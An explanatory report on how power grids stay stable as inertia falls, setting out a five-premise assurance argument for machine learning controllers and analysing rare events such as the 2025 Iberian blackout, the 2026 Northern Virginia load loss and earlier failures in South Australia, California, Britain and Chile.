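# Assurance for machine learning controllers in low-inertia power grids under rare events

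## How a power grid stays stable, and what changes when inertia falls

A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. For about a century, the heavy spinning generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations made this easier, because a large rotating mass slows only gradually when a fault removes part of the supply. Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics instead, and software determines how they respond. As these replace spinning generators, disturbances develop faster. Researchers have proposed machine learning controllers to help contain them.

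The disturbances that matter most are rare, so operating records contain few examples of them, and a training simulation includes only those that somebody thought to add. An engineer who wants to connect a machine learning controller to a real grid therefore needs some reason to trust it during events it was not trained on. What would count as a good reason depends on how a grid stays stable and the several ways it can fail.

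### Frequency and stored energy

The voltage on a European grid completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), while in North America it completes 60. Conventional power stations use synchronous machines, in which magnetic forces keep the rotor turning in step with the grid's voltage. All the synchronous machines on one grid speed up and slow down together. *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), compares them to machines joined by chains.

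When a power station trips (disconnects without warning), customers keep drawing the same power. The kinetic energy of the remaining spinning machines supplies the shortfall, so they slow down and frequency falls. Surplus generation speeds them up and raises frequency. Frequency therefore indicates the balance between generation and load (the power that customers draw), and any device on the grid can measure it.

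Inertia is the energy stored in that rotation. For a whole grid, it is usually measured in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s). One gigawatt-second is the energy needed to supply one gigawatt for one second. British documents use gigavolt-ampere-seconds instead, but the numbers are the same.

How fast frequency falls after a loss follows from an energy balance. Let E be the stored energy at the nominal frequency f0. The energy of a rotating body goes with the square of its speed, so at frequency f the machines hold E × (f/f0)². If the grid loses generation ΔP while load stays the same, this store drains at the rate ΔP. Close to f0, the stored energy changes at the rate (2E/f0) × df/dt. Setting that equal to −ΔP gives

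df/dt = −f0 × ΔP / (2E)

When a grid suddenly loses generation ΔP, frequency initially falls at a rate of f0 × ΔP / (2E), where f0 is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. If a 50 Hz grid with 200 GW·s stored loses 1.8 GW, frequency begins to fall at 50 × 1.8 / 400 = 0.225 Hz per second. With 100 GW·s, it falls at 0.45 Hz per second. Britain starts to disconnect customers automatically at 48.8 Hz. At these rates, if nothing responded, frequency would reach that level in 5.3 seconds with the larger store and 2.7 seconds with the smaller. The machines would still hold about 95% of their energy at that point, because their rotors would have slowed by only 2.4%.

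The formula describes the first instant only. She (2026), in *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems*, gives the fuller balance, a form of what engineers call the swing equation, for a grid that behaves as one rotating mass. In terms of stored energy it reads

(2E/f0) × df/dt = R(t) − ΔP − D × (f − f0)

Here R(t) is the extra power that generators and batteries deliver after the loss, and D is how much load changes per hertz, since many motors draw less power when they turn more slowly. At the instant of the loss, R(t) and the term containing D are both zero, so the equation reduces to the simpler formula.

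### What stops the fall

Synchronous machines automatically release energy as they slow, and the response R(t) adds to this in stages. Batteries can measure the falling frequency and raise their output very quickly. Governors, which open a turbine's steam, gas or water valve when its shaft slows, take longer because they have to move valves and fluids. In a grid with mostly synchronous machines, frequency typically reaches its lowest point five to ten seconds after the loss and settles below normal after twenty to thirty seconds. Over the following minutes, central controls raise generation elsewhere and bring frequency back to normal.

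The lowest point, the frequency minimum (engineers also say "nadir"), decides whether customers lose supply. A simple case shows what sets it. Suppose the response grows steadily from nothing to the full ΔP over T seconds. Until then the rotating machines have to cover the gap, which takes an energy of ΔP × T / 2, and frequency falls in total by

f0 × ΔP × T / (4E)

Halving the response time makes up for halving the inertia. Denholm and colleagues likewise conclude that a grid with slow generators needs more inertia than a grid with fast ones. Inverter-based resources (the solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect through power electronics) remove inertia, but they can also reduce the need for it by responding quickly.

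Britain has been acting on this trade-off. Its grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), keeps the grid's inertia above a set minimum. When the market's schedule would leave less, NESO pays gas-fired stations to run and wind farms to reduce output. According to the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, an earlier policy had lowered the minimum from 140 to 120 GW·s. In May 2026 Ofgem approved a further cut, first to 110 and then to 102 GW·s, with at least ten weeks of trial operation. NESO is to buy 200 MW more of Dynamic Containment, a fast service that batteries provide, and expects to save up to £96 million a year. The table applies the two formulas to a 1.8 GW loss at each inertia level.

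| Stored energy (GW·s) | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Minimum if full response takes 5 s (Hz) | Minimum if full response takes 1 s (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.32 | 49.20 | 49.84 |
| 120 | 0.38 | 49.06 | 49.81 |
| 110 | 0.41 | 48.98 | 49.80 |
| 102 | 0.44 | 48.90 | 49.78 |

The figures leave out the drop in load that occurs as frequency falls, so a real grid would do somewhat better. With a one-second response, the inertia floor hardly matters, but stability then depends almost entirely on that response arriving.

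Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a study for the regulator, agrees that any store of energy will do if it is large and quick enough, but explains how a battery differs from a spinning machine. A battery has to measure a change before acting on it, so the initial fall in frequency is steeper however good the battery is. A battery can also run empty, whereas a synchronous machine keeps supplying energy for as long as it stays in step, and British rules require generators to stay connected down to 47 Hz. Finally, a battery's response depends on software, and the same software may run at many sites, so one design error can affect many of them at once. A learned controller copied across a fleet of batteries would share this weakness.

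Even without machine learning, the evidence for the lower floor took some effort to assemble. In December 2025 Ofgem declined to approve the lower floor and asked NESO for clearer proof that its simulations matched real events and for more openness about its probabilities. NESO calculates that frequency drops below 49.2 Hz once in 7.3 years at the 120 GW·s floor, and once in 23 years with the additional battery response. The regulator's decision also states that the additional response at 102 GW·s keeps the risk the same as it was at 120, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold improvement unless the two comparisons assume different levels of inertia.

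### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, except in the first moments of a disturbance. Voltage varies from place to place, and voltage instability alone can cause a grid to collapse even when it has ample inertia.

In a circuit that contains coils or capacitors, current and voltage peak at different times. For part of each cycle, energy flows into the magnetic field of a motor or transformer, or into the electric field of a cable, and then flows back. Engineers call this exchange reactive power. It does no net work, but it still loads the wires. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Sending reactive power down a long line changes the voltage along the way, so a shortage needs to be corrected in the region where it occurs. Spare generators at the other end of the country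 can correct a fall in frequency but may not be able to correct a voltage problem.

Voltage can fall or rise uncontrollably. It can fall this way when lines already carry nearly as much power as they can deliver. Motors that slow down in the low voltage draw more current, and transformers that automatically restore customers' voltage draw more power through the network, which lowers the voltage further. Voltage can rise uncontrollably when lines carry little power, because a lightly loaded line behaves like a capacitor and supplies reactive power. If generators cannot absorb the surplus, voltage rises until protection systems disconnect some of them, and losing any that were absorbing reactive power raises it further. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 to high voltages of this kind, which more inertia would not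 have corrected.

### Four kinds of stability, and the models behind them

Engineers call a grid stable if, after a disturbance, it settles into a new balance with its main quantities within bounds and practically all of it still connected. They classify failures by mechanism:

- Frequency stability is the ability to keep frequency close to nominal after a serious mismatch between generation and load.
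- Voltage stability is the ability to keep voltages close to nominal throughout the network.
- Rotor-angle stability is the ability of synchronous machines to stay in step with one another. A short circuit makes some machines speed up more than others, and if the angle between their rotors grows too wide, the magnetic forces no longer pull them back together.
- Converter-driven stability is the absence of growing oscillations between the control loops of power-electronic equipment and the rest of the grid. Slow forms oscillate at less than about 10 Hz, while fast ones range from tens of hertz into the thousands.

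Lower inertia affects frequency and can also make rotor swings larger and faster. Studies disagree about the overall effect of adding inverters, which may help or harm stability depending on where they are connected and how their owners have configured them.

The converter-driven class and a class for electrical and mechanical resonance are recent additions to a scheme that dates from 2004. In *Suitable Classification of Power System Stability Phenomena*, Lindner, Abele and colleagues, engineers at the four German transmission operators, call both new classes highly ambiguous and doubt that they give a solid basis for simplifying models. This matters in practice because engineers choose a model according to the kind of instability that seems likely.

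Most studies of frequency and slow voltage changes treat each voltage as a clean 50 or 60 Hz wave whose size and timing drift slowly. This makes calculation quick but leaves out much of the interaction between fast converter controls. An electromagnetic transient simulation follows the actual waveform but needs far more computing power. At the other extreme, a single-point model lumps the whole grid into one rotating mass, as the swing equation above does. Bell found that NESO had used a single-point model for its inertia policy. He considers this reasonable for comparing many options, provided that cautious assumptions account for local effects, since frequency differs between regions in the first seconds after a fault and each device acts on what it measures locally. Even perfect performance on a single-point model is evidence only about how a controller handles frequency, not voltage.

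### Inverters that follow and inverters that form

An inverter turns direct current into alternating current by switching transistors thousands of times a second. A grid-following inverter tracks the timing of the grid's voltage with a control loop called a phase-locked loop, and injects current in time with it. It can add power when frequency drops, if it is programmed to and has energy to spare, but it needs other equipment to maintain the voltage wave it tracks. On a weak part of the grid, where a small change in current causes a large change in local voltage, the inverter's own output disturbs the signal it is tracking, and oscillations can grow.

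A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, and its current depends on the difference between that wave and the grid's. When a generator elsewhere trips, the inverter's output rises at once, much as a synchronous machine's does, without waiting for a frequency measurement. It can do this only while it has stored energy and stays within its current limit. That limit is tight because the inverter's transistors tolerate at most about one and a half times their rated current, while a synchronous machine can briefly deliver several times its rating. A model that omits the current limit may therefore fit small disturbances well but be badly wrong during a short circuit.

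In 2020 Denholm and colleagues described grid-forming inverters as a developing technology that could become integral to a grid with no synchronous machines. On one view, the choice between grid-following and grid-forming control is another setting that an operator can schedule before a disturbance, like power output and reserve capacity. The grid's physical response then depends on settings that a software update can change. Bell therefore wants the operator to have current models of the equipment that others connect, and some ability to manage how they update it.

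### Relays, load shedding and the loss of one element

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set limit. It is meant to protect equipment and people near a fault, but it can worsen a power shortage across the grid if it disconnects a generator to protect it.

Small generators on local networks have loss-of-mains relays, which disconnect them if their section of the network separates from the main grid. Some of these relays trip when frequency changes too fast, others when the timing of the voltage wave shifts suddenly. With less inertia, frequency changes faster after any large loss, so a national disturbance may trip relays meant to detect a local one. NESO considers this risk fully mitigated by a national programme of relay changes and the battery response it now holds. Bell, however, finds significant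 uncertainty about how much small generation is behind each connection point and what relay settings it has.

Underfrequency load shedding is the last automatic defence. Relays disconnect blocks of customers in steps, each at a lower frequency than the one before, until the remaining load matches the remaining generation. Britain has eight steps, beginning at 48.8 Hz. Denholm and colleagues report that shedding starts at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and at 59.3 Hz in Texas, about 1% below normal.

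A relay that disconnects a district also disconnects the solar panels on its local network, so each step of the scheme removes less net load than its designers intended. At noon on a sunny day, a step may even remove more generation than load. Bell questions whether the British arrangement would still prevent a collapse under low inertia and recommends a sector-wide review. The same doubt applies to any new controller that relies on load shedding as its backup.

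Operators try to stay well clear of this point. Their basic rule, N−1 security, is that the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The events listed in the British standard include the loss of a single circuit, a generating unit, the largest source of power or the largest consumer of it. They also include the loss of a double-circuit overhead line, where one fault can take out two circuits at once. NESO's frequency policy requires frequency to stay above 49.2 Hz after the loss of any single generating unit, and normal practice is to bring it back above 49.5 Hz within a minute.

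NESO does not buy additional response to cover every case in which two units fail together, or in which a network fault also trips small generators. Ofgem reports an estimate that doing so would double NESO's spending on Dynamic Containment. Nobody knows the size of the remaining risk well. Two failures are very unlikely to coincide if they are independent, but Bell points out that failures often share a cause. One voltage dip can disconnect several plants, high winds can shut down many turbines, and a change in price can switch thousands of car chargers at once. The disturbances that set off British load shedding in the past twenty years all involved linked failures of some kind. During storms, an overhead line may also fail at 1,000 or even 10,000 times its normal rate.

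### How far a large grid runs without fossil plant

Britain is useful for comparison because its grid is large and has no synchronous link to the continent. Zero-carbon sources, including biomass, supplied 98.8% of its electricity during one half hour on 22 April 2026, a record according to UKERC. In September 2026, the zero-carbon share peaked at 95% but averaged 68%, and gas provided 20.5% of generation, according to NESO's *Britain's Energy Explained* (2026).

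The last few per cent of conventional generation are the hardest to replace. NESO, Britain's system operator, has so far always kept some plant running, typically gas-fired, to keep the grid stable. Replacing the inertia, voltage support and fault current that this plant provides is a different task from replacing its energy, and new control methods would have to be shown to work for that task.

### What a learned controller is

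A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and passes the results to the next layer. Training changes the coefficients in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some measure. A policy is a rule that turns measurements into actions. A battery controller that discharges 10 MW for every 0.01 Hz fall in frequency is a policy with a single coefficient, and a neural network can serve as a policy with thousands. Reinforcement learning fits a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, which might be reduced for every hertz of frequency deviation and every unit of battery energy used. An algorithm then adjusts the coefficients to favour actions that led to higher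 rewards. A disturbance that the simulator never produces has no influence on the trained policy, and one that it produces once in a million runs has very little. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used.

### An assurance argument with five premises

An assurance argument is a structured claim that a system is acceptably safe, with its premises and the evidence for each. For a learned controller on a low-inertia grid, the claim is that the grid will come through a rare disturbance without collapse. It rests on five premises:

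1. The operating envelope, the stated set of grid conditions and disturbances to which the claim applies, covers the disturbances that will occur.
2. The model of the grid is right for those disturbances.
3. The controller keeps the modelled grid within its limits throughout the envelope.
4. Monitoring detects any departure from the envelope.
5. The fallback, meaning the simpler controller, protection scheme or human procedure that takes over from the learned controller, acts in time.

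If premises 1 to 3 all hold, the controller handles the event and premises 4 and 5 are not needed. With rare events, nobody can be sure of premise 1 or premise 2, and if either fails, the argument depends on premises 4 and 5. Premise 3 can be proved or disproved mathematically because it is about a model, but premises 1 and 2 cannot, because they are about how the model relates to the world.

Conventional control already strains the first two. Linked failures fall outside an envelope that lists only single losses. As for the model, NESO's 2025 report compared its simulations with three real disturbances, and Bell gives the grid's inertia during each: 172, 210 and 276 GW·s. The lowest of these is nearly 70% above the new minimum of 102 GW·s. Good agreement at 172 GW·s is some evidence that the model is accurate at 102 GW·s, but how much depends on whether anything else changes as inertia falls,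 such as which relays trip or which inverters begin to oscillate.

Premise 4 also has a gap, because monitoring that compares measurements with the envelope may miss a change in inverter settings. It will catch an unusually large loss or unusually low inertia. But if the settings change while all the readings look ordinary, the error is in the model and shows only once a disturbance begins.

Premise 5 depends on timing, and the formulas for the fall in frequency give a rough deadline. Suppose that a learned controller in charge of the fast response delivers nothing after the 1.8 GW loss, that monitoring takes one second to detect this, and that a fallback then increases its output steadily. With 200 GW·s stored, the fallback then has about 8.7 seconds to reach full output if frequency is to stay above 48.8 Hz. With 100 GW·s it has about 3.3 seconds, and less still if the learned controller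 has meanwhile pushed power in the wrong direction. Turbine governors, which typically need five to ten seconds to halt a fall, might meet the longer deadline but would miss the shorter one, and a human operator would miss both.

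## Rare disturbances: what happened in recent blackouts and near misses

A rare event is a disturbance that happens too seldom for operating records or training data to represent it well. Whether an event is rare therefore depends partly on the data. Lightning hits transmission lines every summer, but a strike that also disconnects a wind farm, part of a gas plant and hundreds of megawatts of small generators may appear once in decades of records.

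Rare events are of three kinds, which cause different problems for an assurance argument:

- An outsized disturbance is a familiar event at an unfamiliar size. Engineers can simulate it by raising one number, provided somebody thinks of raising it that far.
- An unforeseen combination consists of familiar events that coincide or set one another off. A simulator can produce each of them, but the combinations multiply quickly. A grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million triples, before anyone considers their order and timing.
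- A missing mechanism is a behaviour that the operator's models do not contain, such as a protection setting that a manufacturer never disclosed. Further simulation with the same models will not reveal it.

The assurance argument assumes that the grid stays within its operating envelope and that the model of the grid is right. Unusually large disturbances and unforeseen combinations violate the first assumption, and the second fails when the model leaves out a mechanism. Real events often mix these three kinds, and how an event is classified depends on what the operator's models included at the time.

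### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, less than 90 seconds after voltages began to rise. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), names no single cause and leaves liability to the authorities.

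Wind and solar made up about 70% of Spain's generation that morning, much of it in the southwest, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, fewer than usual. Few of them were in the south, which mattered because voltage needs to be corrected locally.

#### Two oscillations and their cure

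Power and voltage in Iberia began oscillating at 0.63 Hz at 12:03, half an hour before the collapse, and continued until 12:08. The panel traced this to power-electronic converters in one area of southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a single solar plant. A slower oscillation, at 0.2 Hz, followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with Iberia swinging against eastern Europe in a pattern engineers have long known.

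Operators judge such oscillations by their damping ratio. At a ratio of zero, an oscillation doesn't shrink. At 6%, each cycle is about 31% smaller than the one before. The Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol to raise this ratio. They cut exports to France, changed the control mode of the direct-current link between the countries, and reconnected transmission lines inside Spain (ten by Bialek's count, eleven by others). Both oscillations then died away. Measurements in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) show that damping of the first oscillation rose from near zero to about 6%, and damping of the second rose to about 4%.

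Good evidence supported reconnecting lines. In the August 1996 blackout in western North America, the loss of two 500 kV lines helped cut the damping of a 0.25 Hz oscillation from about 8% to 2%. Power swings on the lines between Oregon and California then grew from 25 MW to 1,600 MW in about seventy seconds. Several western operators still have standing instructions to reconnect lines when such an oscillation appears.

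In Spain the same remedy raised the voltage. For each phase of a line, the reactive power that the line supplies to the grid is roughly

B × V² − X × I²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are constants that describe the line's capacitance and inductance. Voltage varies little, so the first term stays nearly constant. The second term, which represents absorption, goes with the square of the current, so halving the current removes three quarters of it. Reconnected lines shared the existing current among more paths and added their own capacitance, and lower exports reduced the current again. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage dipped during the oscillations.

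*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, is more critical of the countermeasures. It points out that oscillations kept returning that morning and suggests that hydroelectric plants could have added damping. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish generating companies with an interest in how responsibility was shared, paid for the review. Its criticism is compatible with the measured improvement, since the operators ended each oscillation without removing its source.

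#### The last minute

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages on the 400 kV network were below 420 kV, within the normal range. They then began to rise quickly. The main reason lay in how Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to operate. At a fixed power factor, a plant's reactive power is always the same fraction of its active power:

Q = P × tan(arccos(power factor))

A plant set to absorb reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 takes in about 0.2 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it generates, whatever the local voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at that power factor, the plants absorbed about 100 Mvar less as a result, when the grid needed them to absorb more.

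Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, for reasons the panel could not establish. Net demand from local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels tripped on high voltage. Voltage rose further because the long lines were carrying less power. Protection relays then began to disconnect whole groups of plants.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
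| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, still exporting power |

The Granada plants were absorbing 165 Mvar when they tripped, so losing them raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. Each later trip raised it further. The three trips and the earlier 500 MW reduction together removed more than 2.5 GW in 78 seconds.

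When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV network beside it was at 417.9 kV, within the 435 kV limit set by Spanish rules. The relay tripped because it measured voltage on the plants' side of the transformer, where it was too high. Someone watching only the 400 kV readings would have seen no reason for a generator to disconnect. The panel also found relays with thresholds below the required limits, and some that tripped immediately instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, the highest voltage allowed on the grid.

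#### Why nothing stopped the rise

Spain had equipment that could have held the voltage down. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Several large conventional generators met their required reactive output less than 75% of the time, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for falling short. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. The rest was available, but staff had to decide on and make each connection by hand. Albustami and Taha put the final stage at 38 seconds, too short for manual control.

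Load shedding, the last automatic defence against falling frequency, started on time and worked as designed. Frequency was falling because so many generators had tripped. But disconnecting customers also reduced the current in the lines and removed motors that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose again and more generators tripped.

Extra inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. When the panel simulated the event with significantly higher inertia, Iberia still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the generator trips rapidly weakened the torque that holds machines in step. With more inertia, machines drift apart more slowly, but they still need that torque to pull them back.

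How much inertia Spain had is still disputed. *The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, put it above the level that ENTSO-E recommends. Luis Rouco of Comillas Pontifical University put it about 35% below that level and blamed the blackout on the shortfall. His study, which Malý (2025) summarises in *Spanish blackout 2025*, came out before the panel's final report. Whichever figure is right, the simulations are better evidence on the cause because they vary only the inertia.

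Red Eléctrica also argued that some plants had disconnected when they should not have, and that others had failed to absorb reactive power as required. EPRI's review highlights the operator's own conduct, including more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. The panel's findings support both complaints. UKERC adds that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. Those rules took full effect in March 2026.

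#### What kind of event it was

The blackout began with an unforeseen combination in which the operators' procedure for oscillations undermined their measures for high voltage. The high voltage led to a collapse as relays tripped, and the operator did not know which relays would trip at which voltage. ENTSO-E calls the event the first of its kind, but EPRI found that high voltage had often disconnected Spanish generators and loads before. In April 2026 Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E had also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

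Albustami and Taha ask whether the event was a "black swan", which nobody could have predicted, or a "gray rhino", a visible danger that people neglected. Their method calculates the voltage at each relay after a possible disturbance and checks whether the relay would trip before any control could respond. On four small test grids and one with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every disturbance that led to a further trip. Conventional modelling can therefore represent this mechanism if the relay settings are known. Where they are unknown, the method uses bounds and may not be able to confirm that a plant is safe. Many of the settings in Spain were wrong or unknown, so applying the method there would initially have left many plants unresolved.

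A monitor that used the European incident criteria, which exist for reporting rather than control, would have missed both the oscillations and the overvoltage. In the panel's classification of the incident, reproduced in a March 2026 post on the blog gruizlegal, none of the oscillations met the criteria for a reportable incident. Voltage exceeded its nominal value by more than 10% for 16 seconds, but the rules count a violation only after 30 seconds.

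The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them aimed at root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The recommendations include automatic switching of shunt reactors, voltage control by renewable plants, checks on protection settings, and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

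A grid can also lose a large amount of load at once. Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres, including two groups with peak loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its sleeve and caused a short circuit, apparently because a joint with badly tightened bolts had overheated.

Protection cleared the fault within two to three cycles, or about 33 to 50 milliseconds. As is normal practice, the circuit breakers then reclosed several times in case the fault had gone. The fault remained, so each attempt caused another brief disturbance, which protection again cleared correctly. At 07:56:33, three seconds after one of these attempts, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own backup supplies. This loss of load raised the network voltage. At 07:57:40, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to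 disconnect.

Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the total drop in load at approximately 3,800 MW. Wharton works for PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, and Dominion is the local utility. The preliminary figures for the two waves add up to about 4,070 MW, slightly more than either PJM or Dominion measured. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

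Frequency rose only slightly because the fault happened on the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of eastern North America. The formula for a sudden loss of generation also applies to a loss of load, with the sign reversed. On a 50 Hz grid with 102 GW·s of stored energy, Britain's new minimum, losing 3.8 GW of load would initially raise frequency by 50 × 3.8 / (2 × 102) = 0.93 Hz per second.

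In the second wave, as in the Spanish cascade, high voltage disconnected equipment, which raised the voltage further. This time the loop stopped. Nearby generators automatically absorbed more reactive power, relays switched off capacitor banks that had been supplying it, and operators connected two reactors.

This disturbance was unusually large. PJM had seen data centres drop about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and again in February 2025. In its review of the 2024 event, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, described backup systems that count voltage dips and disconnect from the grid after three within a minute. Repeated reclosing onto a fault can cause such a series of dips. The timing of the July 2026 event fits this explanation, but the preliminary findings do not establish it.

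NERC had issued a formal warning eleven weeks earlier. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at its highest level, dates from 4 May and concerns computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines. In answers to an earlier alert, NERC had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. The new one sets out seven actions:

- collect detailed models of computational loads, including the settings of their backup power systems;
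- study what happens when many of them disconnect together;
- repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use;
- test each site before it goes into service;
- make sure that a correctly cleared fault does not cause such loads to drop off;
- install fault recorders;
- set up direct communication with the sites.

Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to carry out the actions. The July event closely matched what the fifth action is meant to prevent. On 16 July the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. That first set will not cover how large a voltage disturbance a data centre must withstand, which NERC expects to address in 2027.

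PJM compares the problem with one from when solar and wind plants were first becoming common, when manufacturers set many of the plants' inverters to disconnect during minor disturbances.

### Hidden limits in wind and solar plants

South Australia suffered the most serious failure of that kind on 28 September 2016. Tornadoes brought down transmission lines and caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. Wind turbines could ride through a dip, but the control software in many of them limited how many they could ride through in a given period. Beyond that limit, the software cut output to protect the turbines, and nine wind farms reduced their output by a total of 456 MW in under seven seconds. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which ran the grid, had not known about the limit.

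Imports from neighbouring Victoria rose to replace the missing power and overloaded the connection, which tripped and left South Australia on its own with a deficit of around 900 MW. Frequency fell at about 6 Hz per second, while the state's load shedding could cope with about 3 Hz per second. At 6 Hz per second, frequency falls from 49 Hz, where shedding began, to 47 Hz, where generators disconnect, in a third of a second. About 850,000 customers lost power.

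Low inertia contributed to this event. By the formula for the initial fall in frequency, a loss of 0.9 GW that makes frequency fall at 6 Hz per second implies only about 3.75 GW·s of stored energy. But AEMO's modelling indicated that the connection to Victoria would have held if the wind farms had kept generating. The event was an example of a missing mechanism, and low inertia left no time for load shedding that might have contained it. Manufacturers changed the turbine settings soon afterwards.

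Six weeks earlier, on 16 August 2016, smoke and heat from the Blue Cut wildfire in California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power, even though protection had cleared the fault normally. NERC's investigation found that inverters accounting for about 700 MW had tripped because they calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, when the actual frequency never went below 59.86 Hz. A short circuit distorts the voltage wave and shifts its timing, and the inverters estimated frequency from a brief sample of that distorted wave. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped injecting current when voltage left its normal range.

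A short delay before tripping was enough to prevent the false readings from disconnecting plants. The grid models of the time could not have predicted those readings, because such models represent voltage as a clean wave and treat an inverter's frequency estimate as correct. This was another case of a mechanism missing from the models. A controller that receives real frequency measurements might be just as vulnerable if it were trained only on clean ones.

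A near miss in the eastern United States on 6 April 2026 suggests that engineers are still discovering mechanisms like these. Workers had taken a 500 kV line out of service for maintenance while another line nearby was already out, which left an area with several solar plants weakly connected. Voltage and reactive power began to oscillate at 0.22 Hz over a wide region, and the oscillation stopped when the line returned to service. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report from an initial analysis that the solar plants' controllers became unstable on the weakened network. If that is right, every device was working, no fault had occurred, and only the network around the controllers had changed.

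### Failures that share a cause

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW because its voltage controls became unstable, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped, removing another 244 MW. Loss-of-mains relays also disconnected small generators, about 150 MW because the voltage wave shifted and about 350 MW because frequency changed too fast.

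The operator was holding about 1,000 MW of fast response, enough for the largest single loss it expected. Little Barford's two gas turbines then tripped as well, bringing the total loss to nearly 1,900 MW. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. The first step of load shedding, the fallback, stopped the fall but disconnected more than a million customers for nearly an hour.

The event was an unforeseen combination in which one lightning strike set off nearly all the losses. It also involved a missing mechanism, the instability at Hornsea, whose owner corrected the control software soon afterwards. The longest disruption was on the railways. Two classes of commuter train shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, although their specification required them to keep running for a time at lower frequencies. About half of the roughly sixty affected trains could not restart until a technician arrived.

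UKERC notes that the British inquiries recommended closer checks on whether companies deliver the support services they sell to the operator. Six years later, Spain's conventional generators also fell short in delivering support services.

Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 began at 15:16, when protection equipment disconnected both circuits of a 500 kV line even though there was no fault on the grid. The line was carrying about 1,800 MW from solar plants in the north towards the centre of the country. The grid split in two and collapsed, and more than 90% of the population lost power. Relays on such a line compare the current at its two ends over a communications link, so a problem with the link can produce the same reading as a short circuit. Chile's grid coordinator traced the disconnection to the line owner's protection and communications equipment.

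A double-circuit line is meant to provide redundancy, so that if one circuit fails, the other keeps operating. In this event, both circuits failed together because they shared equipment. That makes the event an unforeseen combination of failures, although a planner who had treated the whole line as one element would have counted it as a single loss.

### Devices that followed their settings

In almost all of these cases, a conventional automatic device operated according to its settings, which nobody had checked against the event that occurred.

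| Event | Kind of rare event | Device | Setting or behaviour that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | Missing mechanism | Wind turbine controls | Limit on the number of voltage dips |
| California, 2016 | Missing mechanism | Solar inverters | Immediate trip on an estimated frequency below 57 Hz |
| Great Britain, 2019 | Unforeseen combination | Relays on small generators | Trip on fast frequency change or a shift in wave timing |
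| Chile, 2025 | Unforeseen combination | Line protection | Trip after a communications problem |
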